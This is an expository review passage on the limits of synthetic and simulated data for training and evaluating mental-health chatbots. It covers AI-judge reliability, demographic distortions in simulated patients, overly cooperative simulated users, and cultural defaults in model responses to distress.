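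This is the best evidence here that generated sessions can be good training data, but the therapists judged only single replies to single messages. A model could write an excellent first reply and still handle the next 20 turns badly, and Gong and colleagues found the differences in those later turns. Psych8k also consists of single questions and answers, so the rival model couldn't have learned from it how a session develops.

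Two other projects, both by Mandal and colleagues, tested longer conversations or separated training and test data more carefully, but neither included unaltered real sessions. MAGneT trained the same Llama model on Psych8k, CACTUS or its own sessions, and no invented client appeared in both the training and test sets. Graph2Counsel compared four synthetic training sets in conversations of up to 40 turns. A copy of the same Llama model without this training played the client, and a conversation could end early if this client was satisfied. Generated clients tend to cooperate too readily, so their satisfaction is a weak test of a counselor.

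The PsyDial comparison is the closest to a fair test because both versions of its training data came from the same sessions. The model trained on the rewritten version won, but this may be because the AI judge favors long replies, so it is still unclear whether the differences in the data make models worse for clients.

### When AI does the grading

AI judges generally give higher scores than human experts do. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Four AI judges and three people with psychiatric training scored every reply on seven qualities. The AI judges were fairly reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance.

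A judge that scores every model too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Suppose experts give model A 3.0 points and model B 3.4. If a judge adds one point to both, B still ranks first. But if the judge favors A's style and adds 1.0 to A and only 0.5 to B, they get 4.0 and 3.9, and the ranking reverses. Such uneven scoring is the risk when a GPT model grades models trained on text from another GPT model.

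Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating how well the judges agreed with the experts. Their results therefore show how well an AI judge can rank models overall, but give less evidence about whether it will detect one dangerous reply.

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate replies to 100 real questions from an online counseling site. Human therapists and three language models wrote the replies, and five professionals rated each reply. Eight AI judges then rated the same replies and tried to pick out the harmful or incorrect sentences.

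Seven of the eight judges found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged as toxic. The best judges found 37.5% of the unauthorized medical advice in GPT-4's replies, and no judge found more than 11.1% of the unauthorized medical advice in Llama 3.3's. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 61.3% of the flagged factual errors in the human therapists' replies but none of those in the language models' replies. If other judges also miss more errors in language models' replies than in therapists' replies, they would favor a model that writes like an AI over one that writes like a therapist.

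The paper also stresses that every AI judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals ranked it below. The professionals' average scores were nearly tied, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds.

Using several AI judges may not help much. When Vu and colleagues had a panel of four judges grade the SQPsych sessions, it gave nearly perfect scores where the psychotherapists were more critical. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the psychotherapists, so averaging their scores would keep whatever biases they share. The judges in all three studies were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

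## Do simulated people resemble the groups they stand for?

Simulated people can seem believable individually even when the group as a whole doesn't resemble any real population. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write profiles of 1,000 low-income women. An expert who read the profiles one at a time might find nothing wrong, yet the simulated women could be twice as depressed on average as real low-income women. A developer who used the profiles to train or test a chatbot would be using the wrong mix of people.

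### Believable one at a time

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, compared simulated people with real ones using the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression. Scores run from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 generated the simulated answers. Keough chose these low-cost models because a developer who needs thousands of simulated patients would probably use them.

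Each model answered for 120 demographic profiles, which combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Half the prompts presented the profile as a clinician's intake form, and half as the person's own description, such as "I am single". The instructions called for answers that were statistically likely for such a person in the US population. Repeating each prompt 30 times produced 28,800 responses in total.

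The real scores came from NHANES, a nationally representative US government health survey. NHANES doesn't report gender identity, so the main comparisons use only the cisgender profiles, which account for half of the responses.

Most responses made sense individually. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for considering treatment, but a diagnosis of depression also requires low mood or a loss of interest. Among responses that scored 10 or more, 97.3% included at least one of these two symptoms at a high enough level to meet that requirement. The check is fairly easy, since about 90% would have passed by chance with the same total scores. GLM-4.7 did no better than its own chance level.

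The averages were much less realistic:

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |

Every simulated group Keough could check scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. As a result, 18.2% of the simulated people reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of real adults. A clinic that planned its staffing from the simulated data would expect more than twice as many cases as it should.

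The simulated scores also bunched together. Most real adults (77%) score 4 or less, while 55% of the simulated people scored between 5 and 9. About one real adult in 170 scores 20 or more, which counts as severe, but only 16 of the 28,800 simulated responses did. All 16 were from simulated transgender people, so a developer who searched the data for severely depressed patients would find none among the 14,400 cisgender responses.

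Simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher on average than simulated cisgender women, and the gap between simulated transgender and cisgender men was 3.4 points. We can't tell whether these gaps are realistic. The US government collected PHQ-8 scores and gender identity in the same national survey in 2022, but it has not released a file that contains both.

### Why not subtract four points?

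The simulated cisgender scores are about four points too high on average. Subtracting four from each would correct the overall average but leave the low-income profiles about 1.5 points too high and the high-income ones about 1.3 points too low.

It would also leave the differences between racial groups wrong. Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the real survey but 0.13 points lower in the simulation, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Hispanic and White adults disappeared too, although Asian adults still scored lower than White adults. A researcher looking for racial disparities in this data could wrongly conclude that two of them don't exist. These gaps are small on a 24-point scale, and two of the four models scored the Black profiles higher than the White ones, while the other two scored them lower.

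Keough found that the errors for race, gender, income and relationship status don't simply add up when a person belongs to several groups. If a developer subtracted a separate correction for each characteristic, the results for some combinations would still be off by about 0.4 points. An error that size is negligible for one simulated patient but would bias a large dataset.

Subtracting points can't supply the missing severe cases, and lowering every score moves the most depressed simulated people even further from the severe range. Which symptoms went together also varied across the simulated profiles, especially between income levels and between transgender and cisgender profiles, and changing total scores doesn't change those patterns.

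Keough also counts instability as a failure, because two responses to the same prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. This would be serious in a tool that assesses one patient, but it is less clearly a fault in a simulated population, since two real people with the same profile often score differently too.

### Which real people should they match?

The low-income profiles look worst in the table partly because of how Keough first chose the comparison group. These profiles described people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, but the survey group included low-income people with any insurance or none. Those on Medicaid tend to be more depressed, partly because some of them qualify through disability. When Keough matched on both income and Medicaid, the real average rose from 4.25 to 5.52, and the difference fell from 5.48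 to 4.21. The low-income profiles are still far too depressed, but by about as much as the White profiles.

Other features of the comparison probably exaggerate the error. NHANES interviewers asked the questions aloud, and people may admit to fewer symptoms that way than in writing. Depression has also become more common since 2005 to 2018, the period the main comparison covers. Using data from 2021 to 2023 reduces the differences by about 0.9 to 1.3 points, though every group still scores too high.

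Each prompt also described a single profile and asked for likely answers, so the models never had to invent 30 different people. This makes the lack of severe cases weaker evidence than the high averages. The prompt design doesn't explain the high averages, because the most common real score is 0, and a model that always described the most common kind of person would produce scores that were too low. The most common simulated score was 8.

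The general public may be the wrong comparison for a therapy chatbot. Keough's instructions called the simulated person a "Standardized Patient", which could suggest someone who is already unwell. Keough estimates that people who visit a primary care doctor average between 4.6 and 5.6, which would make the simulated average of 7.0 only 1.4 to 2.4 points too high. People starting antidepressants averaged about 12 in one study, although they had to score at least 7 to take part. The simulated people could therefore be too depressed to represent the public but not depressed enough to represent patients starting treatment.

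### Marijuana in otherwise identical records

Models can also assign problems to one group that they rarely assign to another. In *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Britain generated psychiatric records because real ones are hard to share.

The researchers combined different ages, diagnoses, treatments and other details into 12,960 short patient stories. The stories formed three equal sets, identical except that the patients were White British in one, Afro-Caribbean in another and first-generation Afro-Caribbean in the third. Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, then wrote four documents for each story, including an assessment and a care plan.

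Llama used "marijuana" 25 times in the White British records and 1,189 times in the two Afro-Caribbean sets, or about 24 times as often per set. For "cocaine", the counts were 259 and 1,857, or about 3.6 times as often per set. Mistral showed a much smaller difference, with 26 and 77 mentions of "marijuana", or about 1.5 times as often per set.

Although the ratio is 24, at most 3.4% of Llama's Afro-Caribbean documents mention marijuana, since each set contains 17,280 documents per model. Llama also used "cannabis", the more usual British word, over 4,000 times, but Sharoff and colleagues don't break that count down by ethnicity. Word counts also don't distinguish patients who use a drug from patients who deny using it. But none of this explains why Llama wrote so differently about patients who differed only in ethnicity.

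A reviewer could easily miss the pattern. One of the researchers, a professor of mental health nursing, read a sample of the documents and found the patient stories mostly realistic, despite many clinical errors. A single record of an Afro-Caribbean patient who smokes marijuana is plausible. The bias appears only when someone compares thousands of matched records, and a model trained on them could learn it without anyone noticing.

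Both models are small and date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence of what a current model would write. But like the results from SQPsych's seven models, they show that the choice of generator can matter a great deal.

### Where generated people did match

An earlier project, *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024), had more encouraging results. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to write 3,120 posts about the main source of stress in its life, each as a depressed woman or man from one of four racial groups. They compared the posts with an existing analysis of 2,607 survey answers from real patients.

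By the researchers' count, eight of the eleven main topics in the posts, including work, money, health and family, also appeared in the patients' answers. Several differences between groups matched as well. Women's posts dealt more with health and relationships, and White people's posts dealt less with money. Posts by Asian people were more often about school, as earlier research had found.

The topics didn't always match closely. The researchers scored how similar each pair of topics was by comparing their keywords. Two sets of random words would score about 0.75. The money topics scored 0.94, a clear match, but the family topics scored only 0.78.

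GPT-3 also got some group differences wrong. It attributed money worries more often to men, but the real patients who mentioned them were more often women. It linked the pandemic most closely with Asian people, although earlier research had found that Hispanic people were hit especially hard. The posts it wrote as African Americans often dealt with racism and police violence, which weren't among the topics in the patients' answers. That could be a stereotype, but other research has linked hostile encounters with the police to depressed mood, so the survey may have missed a real problem.

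None of the generated posts mentioned suicide or self-harm, though real people with depression do write about them. Mori and colleagues suspect that restrictions on the model caused the omission, and they advise against adding generated posts to real data. A chatbot trained only on the generated posts would have no examples of a user bringing up suicide.

In all these studies, the researchers chose the groups. If a developer leaves that choice to the model, the simulated people can be far less varied. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires and had them generate a profile of the person behind each one. GPT-4o made 99% of these people White and only 0.1% politically conservative. From the same answers, GPT-3.5 made 91% of them women and GPT-4o made 26% women. The answers came from an earlier simulation,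 so there was no real group to match, but the two models' percentages of women can't both be right.

The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a personality trait measured by the questionnaire. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94% in GPT-4o's output but stayed below 1% in GPT-3.5's. Amidei and colleagues worry that such a shift portrays being LGBTQ+ as a sign of illness. A developer who asked only for "difficult" or "disturbed" patients might get a similar skew without mentioning any group.

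### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated user has to respond to the model in training, so its manner matters as well as its background. The best comparisons with real people come from customer service and use a test called τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. Either a language model or a person can play the customer, following written instructions about what to ask for. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records.

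In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 shopping tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English. GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation.

To see how well simulated customers predicted these results, the researchers calculated

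E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that difficulty. Say the agent succeeds with simulated customers on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, while with people it succeeds on 40% and 60%. If the two kinds of task are equally common, both averages are 50%, but E is 20 points.

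These were the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country:

| Group, from best to worst match | E, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated customers matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least closely. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the figure for African American English comes from only 22 people.

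The simulated customers had no dialect or nationality, and the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The high E for speakers of African American English therefore partly reflects worse service, which the simulation did not show. Indian participants, by contrast, had a success rate close to the simulated average of 50%, but the simulation incorrectly predicted which tasks would go well for them.

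Some of the error would appear even with perfect simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated attempts, then used those same attempts in the comparison. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it fails all five attempts about a third of the time. The task would then count as having a 0% success rate, and people would seem to do surprisingly well on it. This affects every group, so it doesn't explain the gaps between them. But each row of the table covers only about 160 conversations across six levels of difficulty, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

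Simulated customers were also more polite than any of the human groups. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. They asked questions in 19% of their messages, compared with 10% for people and 4% for the Nigerian participants.

### An easier customer

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people in the United States, 165 tasks and 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with some.

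In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postal code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later, when asked to identify the order, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the name and postal code in a full sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

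Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they politely suggested something else, while real people were more likely to repeat themselves or complain.

The difference in success rates doesn't mean people were less satisfied. People rated 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures as successful, and a third of those it marked as successes as failures or only partly successful. The program can't detect, for example, when an agent was right to refuse a request. The participants were also playing a part, and someone who really wants a refund may behave differently.

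A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is realistic, either. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people all produced success rates below the human one. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models were bad at following the task instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated after mistakes, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Although it became less polite, as they had hoped, it expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate, and showed no more emotion than before. This was a small test of one prompt, so another might work better.

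### What a model learns from an easy partner

If a simulated user is too cooperative, some useful behavior never earns the model anything extra in training. Asking questions is a good example.

Suppose a chatbot needs one fact to give good advice, such as that the user has stopped taking their medication. Good advice earns 1 point and bad advice earns 0. The chatbot can answer at once or ask a question first, which always reveals the fact but costs 0.1 points because it takes longer. If a simulated user volunteers the fact 95% of the time, the average scores are

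answer at once: 0.95

ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

Training therefore favors answering at once. If real users volunteer the fact only 40% of the time, answering at once scores 0.40 on average, while asking first still scores 0.90. The chatbot has learned the worse habit, even though its score rose throughout training. This could well happen with simulated patients, because generated counseling clients tend to disclose their problems early.

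Suh and colleagues' writing experiment found no detectable benefit from practice with a basic role-playing user. They also tested more realistic simulated users, and AI judges graded the resulting assistants against checklists on 1,024 tasks from real chats. After practice with the basic role-player, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 55% of the time. The win rate was 60% when the role-player opened with a real user's first message, and 61% when it had a personality, such as being impatient. It rose to 68% after practice with a model trained on real users' messages, and to 75% with a larger model of that kind.

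Compared with the basic role-player, the model trained on real messages helped most with creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items. For math and coding, the difference was too small to detect. Unlike the answer to a math problem, a good story depends on what the user wants. Good counseling probably does too, so an unrealistic simulated user may do more harm there than in math.

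Two other projects trained agents with more realistic users. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and then on 13 kinds of realistic behavior. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a much more general model, in tests with nine simulated users that were new to both. That is a fairly demanding test, but it included no people, and the nine simulated users may share some unrealistic habits.

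*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) did test its agents with people. Its method uses a program to write personalities for simulated users, then repeatedly revises that program. Each version scores higher if its users match real ones on 19 measures, such as message length and how often they object, and if they cover the range of real behavior. In live conversations, agents trained with these simulated users completed 23% more tasks than the default versions. Hand-written instructions had backfired for Zhou and colleagues, so checking each revision against real conversations may explain the improvement. For the customer service tasks, that check required only 495 real conversations.

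There is also evidence that ordinary simulated users can be good enough for training agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, describes UserRL, a project that trained agents with language models playing the user in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. With the best training method, a mid-sized open model outperformed commercial ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result. The survey notes that real users are often vaguer than the cooperative simulated ones in such projects.

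These findings are compatible if a cooperative partner can teach a model to complete a clearly defined task but not to work out what a hesitant person needs. None of these projects trained an AI counselor with simulated patients and then tested it with real ones, so the size of the problem in therapy is unknown.

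## Which culture's view of distress and help does the model apply?

Language models mostly apply a Western view of distress and help by default, even when a user's messages suggest a different one. Changing the conversation's language can shift that view, though not always in a way that helps the user. Substitute data could make the problem worse or better, depending on whose conversations it contains.

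### What varies

Some people with depression talk first about sadness, and others about tiredness, pain or bad sleep. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews clinical studies of this difference. In one, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of White Australian patients. The usual explanation is stigma, since someone can ask for help with exhaustion without being labeled mentally ill.

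The pattern has exceptions. Another study found that Chinese patients were more likely than Canadian ones to report depressed mood. The results also depend on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires.

Cultures also differ in how much stigma they attach to mental illness and in what that stigma puts at risk. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) cites research linking mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian settings to shame, loss of face and damage to the family's reputation. Advice to "seek therapy" could therefore make a person in these settings feel worse.

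In *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) collected examples of such differences in CultureCare, a dataset of 462 Reddit posts containing 1,729 messages of distress. The writers identified with Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. One Jewish writer described a broken engagement as a major embarrassment in their community, and another had started meeting a rabbi one-on-one. The German posts dealt more often with relationships, isolation and money.

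Many of the writers were unhappy with the norms around them. An Arabic writer complained that people blamed their distress on a failure to pray, and another had come out as gay and been rejected. A model trained only on the norms of these writers' culture might give them the same advice they were trying to get away from.

### Cutting ties with a parent

Suppose a 24-year-old woman who lives with her parents tells a chatbot that she feels worthless and can't sleep, and that her mother criticizes her every day. The chatbot advises her to move out and stop all contact until her mother respects her boundaries.

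Under one set of norms, adults choose how close to stay to their parents, and moving out at 24 is ordinary. The advice may be hasty, but it protects her, and she can reverse the decision later.

Under another set of cultural norms, an adult child owes her parents lifelong care and respect. If she cuts ties, she may lose her home, her relatives' support and perhaps her chance of marrying. She may also believe she has done something wrong, which could deepen her depression. Better advice might be to ask an aunt to speak to her mother, or to spend a few hours each day away from home.

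Neither set of norms makes the mother's criticism harmless, and if the mother were violent, the woman's safety should come first under both. But the norms affect what she would lose by choosing each option, and therefore which option is best. The same words then need different replies, which is concept shift unless the training data records which norms the woman lives by.

The chatbot can't tell from her nationality alone whether she shares her mother's view of family duty or has wanted to leave for years. It could find out by asking what would happen if she moved out.

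### Do models know how depression is described elsewhere?

Sakai and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the clinical pattern. They told five models to answer as a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia. The model then chose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, of which five were bodily and nine psychological. Half the prompts only mentioned the nationality, and half also told the model to consider the person's culture. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and calculated

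A = P(bodily | Eastern) − P(bodily | Western)

where each P is the share of chosen symptoms that were bodily. If 45% of the choices were bodily for Eastern personas and 35% for Western ones, A would be 0.10. A positive A matches the clinical pattern.

In English, only three of the 30 combinations of model, number of choices and prompt wording matched it. When the models chose three or five symptoms, the gap between Eastern and Western personas was usually three to five percentage points, in either direction.

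The models mostly picked the same symptoms whoever they were playing. Tiredness and depressed mood each appeared in about 60% of possible cases. Suicidal thoughts almost never appeared in English, and appeared in only about 6% of possible cases in the other languages. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses mentions of suicide, and Mori and colleagues suspected something similar when GPT-3's posts about depression never mentioned it.

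The researchers then wrote the Eastern prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. The match improved in 15 of the 30 combinations, the number expected if language helped or hurt at random. Only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant, and GPT-4o's match got worse throughout.

Four of the five models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger current models may do better. The symptoms came from an American diagnostic manual, which may leave out some ways people elsewhere describe depression.

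### The same questions in Chinese and English

Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same questionnaires in English and Chinese. The questionnaires measure stigma in people and include statements such as "Depression is a sign of personal weakness." Each model answered every item 100 times in each language.

GPT-4o expressed more stigma in Chinese than in English on all seven measures. Qwen3 did so on six and showed no difference on the seventh. On a five-point scale of how ashamed a person would feel to seek help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, one of the largest gaps.

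The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than the significance tests. On one seven-point scale, GPT-4o's scores differed by only 0.05. That difference seems to count as significant only because the test treated 2,800 answers as independent, when they were 100 repeats of 28 questions at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

The researchers also gave the models two practical tasks. The first was to spot stigmatizing remarks in conversations about a person with mental health problems. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 caught 54.7% and 44.1%. Neither model raised noticeably more false alarms in one language than in the other.

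In the second task, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The difference between the languages was largest for moderate and severe cases, where underestimating does the most harm. The models overestimated the mildest cases in both languages, but less so in Chinese.

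The Chinese posts were machine translations of English ones, so some of the distress may not have carried over. A second translation method produced broadly the same pattern, though the size of the effect varied. The experiment shows that language affects a model's judgment, but not how well the models judge posts that Chinese people wrote themselves.

Sakai and colleagues count it as a failure when a model treats Chinese and American patients alike, while Xu and Hu worry when a model treats Chinese and English text differently. They can both be right, though their positions seem opposed. A model should recognize that one person's "I'm always tired" may mean what another person's "I'm always sad" does. But it shouldn't rate the same symptoms as less serious when they are described in Chinese, or stigmatize someone for having them, even if many Chinese people do.

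### Can a model adapt to the person?

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up a user's norms from earlier conversations. They created 60 fictional people, ten each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. They randomly set each person to accept or reject each value listed for their culture, so people from the same culture differed.

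Those values determined the person's norms. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions was based on two values, respect for authority and politeness. A person who accepted both values followed the norm, and a person who rejected both avoided it. If a person accepted only one, the researchers treated them as neutral and didn't score the norm.

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each person, which revealed these norms without naming the culture. The models being tested then answered 52 real health questions as if each person had asked them. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist for each person and graded the replies. These were the results when GPT-5.2 itself took the test:

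| What the model had besides the question | Adapted to norms the person followed | Adapted to norms the person avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Most of the score in the right-hand column came from the model's usual answer, which Varadarajan and colleagues call a "Western default", since the model got 47.3% even when it knew nothing about the person. The column is therefore weak evidence that the model resists stereotypes. For example, a reply that never mentions elders already suits someone who doesn't want their elders to make medical decisions.

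The left-hand column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The average Chinese persona had almost 16 scored norms, and a sensible answer to one health question can't address them all. The grading was also rough, since two human annotators agreed with each other on 74% of a sample and with GPT-5.2 on only 64% and 62%. But these problems don't easily explain a rate of only 22.2% when the model was given the person's norms.

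### Does it help to name the culture?

The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, in which the developer tells the model the user's culture or asks it to answer as someone from that culture. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early test, which placed GPT's answers to ten survey questions on a map of national values and measured their distance from each country's real answers, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Matching a country's average answers is easier than helping one of its citizens, because the average doesn't have to suit any particular person.

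Liu and colleagues tested cultural prompting on the CultureCare posts with three small models. An OpenAI model scored the replies for cultural awareness from 1 to 5:

| Instructions | Aya | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Reply as someone from the writer's culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow guidelines for cross-cultural counseling | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
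| Use labels that mark the cultural references in the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three of the above additions | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Naming the culture helped a little, but it didn't make the replies more emotionally supportive. The researchers conclude that it works less well than the guidelines or the labels, though it improved Llama's cultural awareness more than either did. Evaluators from each culture always ranked either the labels or the full combination first for cultural awareness. This result has limited practical use because people from the writer's culture made the labels by hand, and a chatbot wouldn't normally have them.

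All three models scored lowest on the German posts, which doesn't fit a simple account of Western bias. The problems in those posts may have had less to do with culture, leaving the models less to acknowledge.

Two psychologists compared some of the replies with the most popular Reddit comments. They agreed that the models' replies added no new distress 80% of the time, versus 28% for the Reddit comments. Popular Reddit comments are a low standard for a counselor, but they are also the kind of text a chatbot trained on forums would learn to imitate.

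The main objection to cultural prompting is that it replaces one default with another. Suppose 70% of users from some country want their parents involved in treatment decisions and 30% don't. A model that never suggests involving parents suits only the 30%. If naming the country in the prompt makes the model always suggest it, the model suits the 70%, but the other 30% may include people whose parents are causing their distress. Asking the user would suit nearly everyone and take one extra message.

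The CCBench results give this objection some support. When DeepSeek-R1 was given a list of the person's norms instead of the earlier conversations, it adapted to 23.7% of the norms people followed, up from 4.4%. But its rate for norms people avoided fell from 46.0% to 27.7%, even though the list identified those norms. Gemini and Llama changed in the same way. Mentioning a norm seems to make some models apply it, even to a person who has rejected it.

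Switching languages has a similar problem. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that asking everyday questions in Chinese moved the answers toward East Asian customs instead of removing the bias. To reduce it, they had five simulated people from different regions debate each question, then had a model summarize what their views had in common. With GPT-4o and English questions, the share of answers that a panel of AI judges rated unbiased rose from 69% to 86%. A neutral answer is fine for a question about holiday food, but the woman with the critical mother needs advice that fits her family.

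### Translation as a substitute

Developers who lack conversations in a language often translate English ones. A Greek translation of an American's post still describes American parents, an American workplace and American ideas about when to see a therapist. *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs* (2024) used a model to translate English posts into six languages, and acknowledges that cultural differences didn't carry over correctly.

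*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested how translation affects models' ability to detect depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers took eight sets of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, and translated each post into English and back. They then tested seven models on both versions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

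In Raihan and colleagues' tests, the models generally did worse on the translated posts. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost exactly 0.06, even though the translated Portuguese posts were much closer in meaning to the originals (a similarity score of 0.86) than the Spanish ones were (0.36). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the loss depends on the language and the quality of the translation. Real measurements would rarely be so uniform, so someone should check the numbers before relying on the size of the loss.

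A developer can also translate the simulated patient. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) started with 12 English profiles of people with different levels of depression and changed only the nationality and language to produce patients who spoke Mandarin, Bengali or Hindi. A model playing the therapist interviewed each patient. Other models then compared pairs of conversations and judged which patient was more depressed.

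Every judge did best in English. Llama, the weakest, was right in 84% of the English pairs it didn't call a tie but only 45% of the Bengali ones, slightly worse than guessing. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing two details isn't enough to preserve the signs of depression. They also concede that they can't tell whether the low accuracy comes from the dialogues or the judges.

The results from the best judge, GPT-4o-mini, suggest that the judges were a large part of the problem. It ordered 61 of the 66 pairs correctly in Bengali and 63 in English, so the Bengali text must still have contained most of the information about severity. Its score dropped more in Mandarin, where it ordered 57 correctly.

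Even a perfect score would show only that the more depressed patients still sounded more depressed. No clinician or native speaker checked whether the simulated Bangladeshi patients talked like Bangladeshi patients or like Americans.

### What local examples add

For *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), Faria, Moin and colleagues collected 625 real requests for help in Bangladesh from public Facebook groups, viewers' questions to a television program and questionnaires that students had agreed to fill in. Two Bangladeshi clinical psychologists answered 188 of the requests, and three models answered the rest. Grok 4 scored the replies from 1 to 5.

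Cultural fit was the weakest point of all three models:

| Who replied | No examples | Examples from the psychologists | Examples, plus instructions to reflect on the person's feelings and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The psychologists' own replies averaged 4.6. The examples helped, but it's less clear that this was because they were local. Faria and colleagues didn't test examples from psychologists in another country, which might have raised the scores too. Grok 4's scores agreed least with psychologists' ratings for requests about self-destructive thoughts and sexual abuse, where mistakes matter most.

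Training on local posts can help models recognize distress, though this is a much narrower task than answering the person who wrote the post. When Raihan and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the original-language posts, F1 scores for detecting depression rose in 29 of 32 cases. Gemma 2's score on the Russian posts went from 0.69 to 0.83.

### Would models have a Western default without privacy rules?

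Models would almost certainly show a cultural bias even if privacy rules did not restrict therapy records. None of the models that Sakai and colleagues tested was specially trained on mental health data, yet they barely distinguished between Eastern and Western patients. Tan and colleagues blame the large share of Western text in general training data, which has little to do with therapy records.

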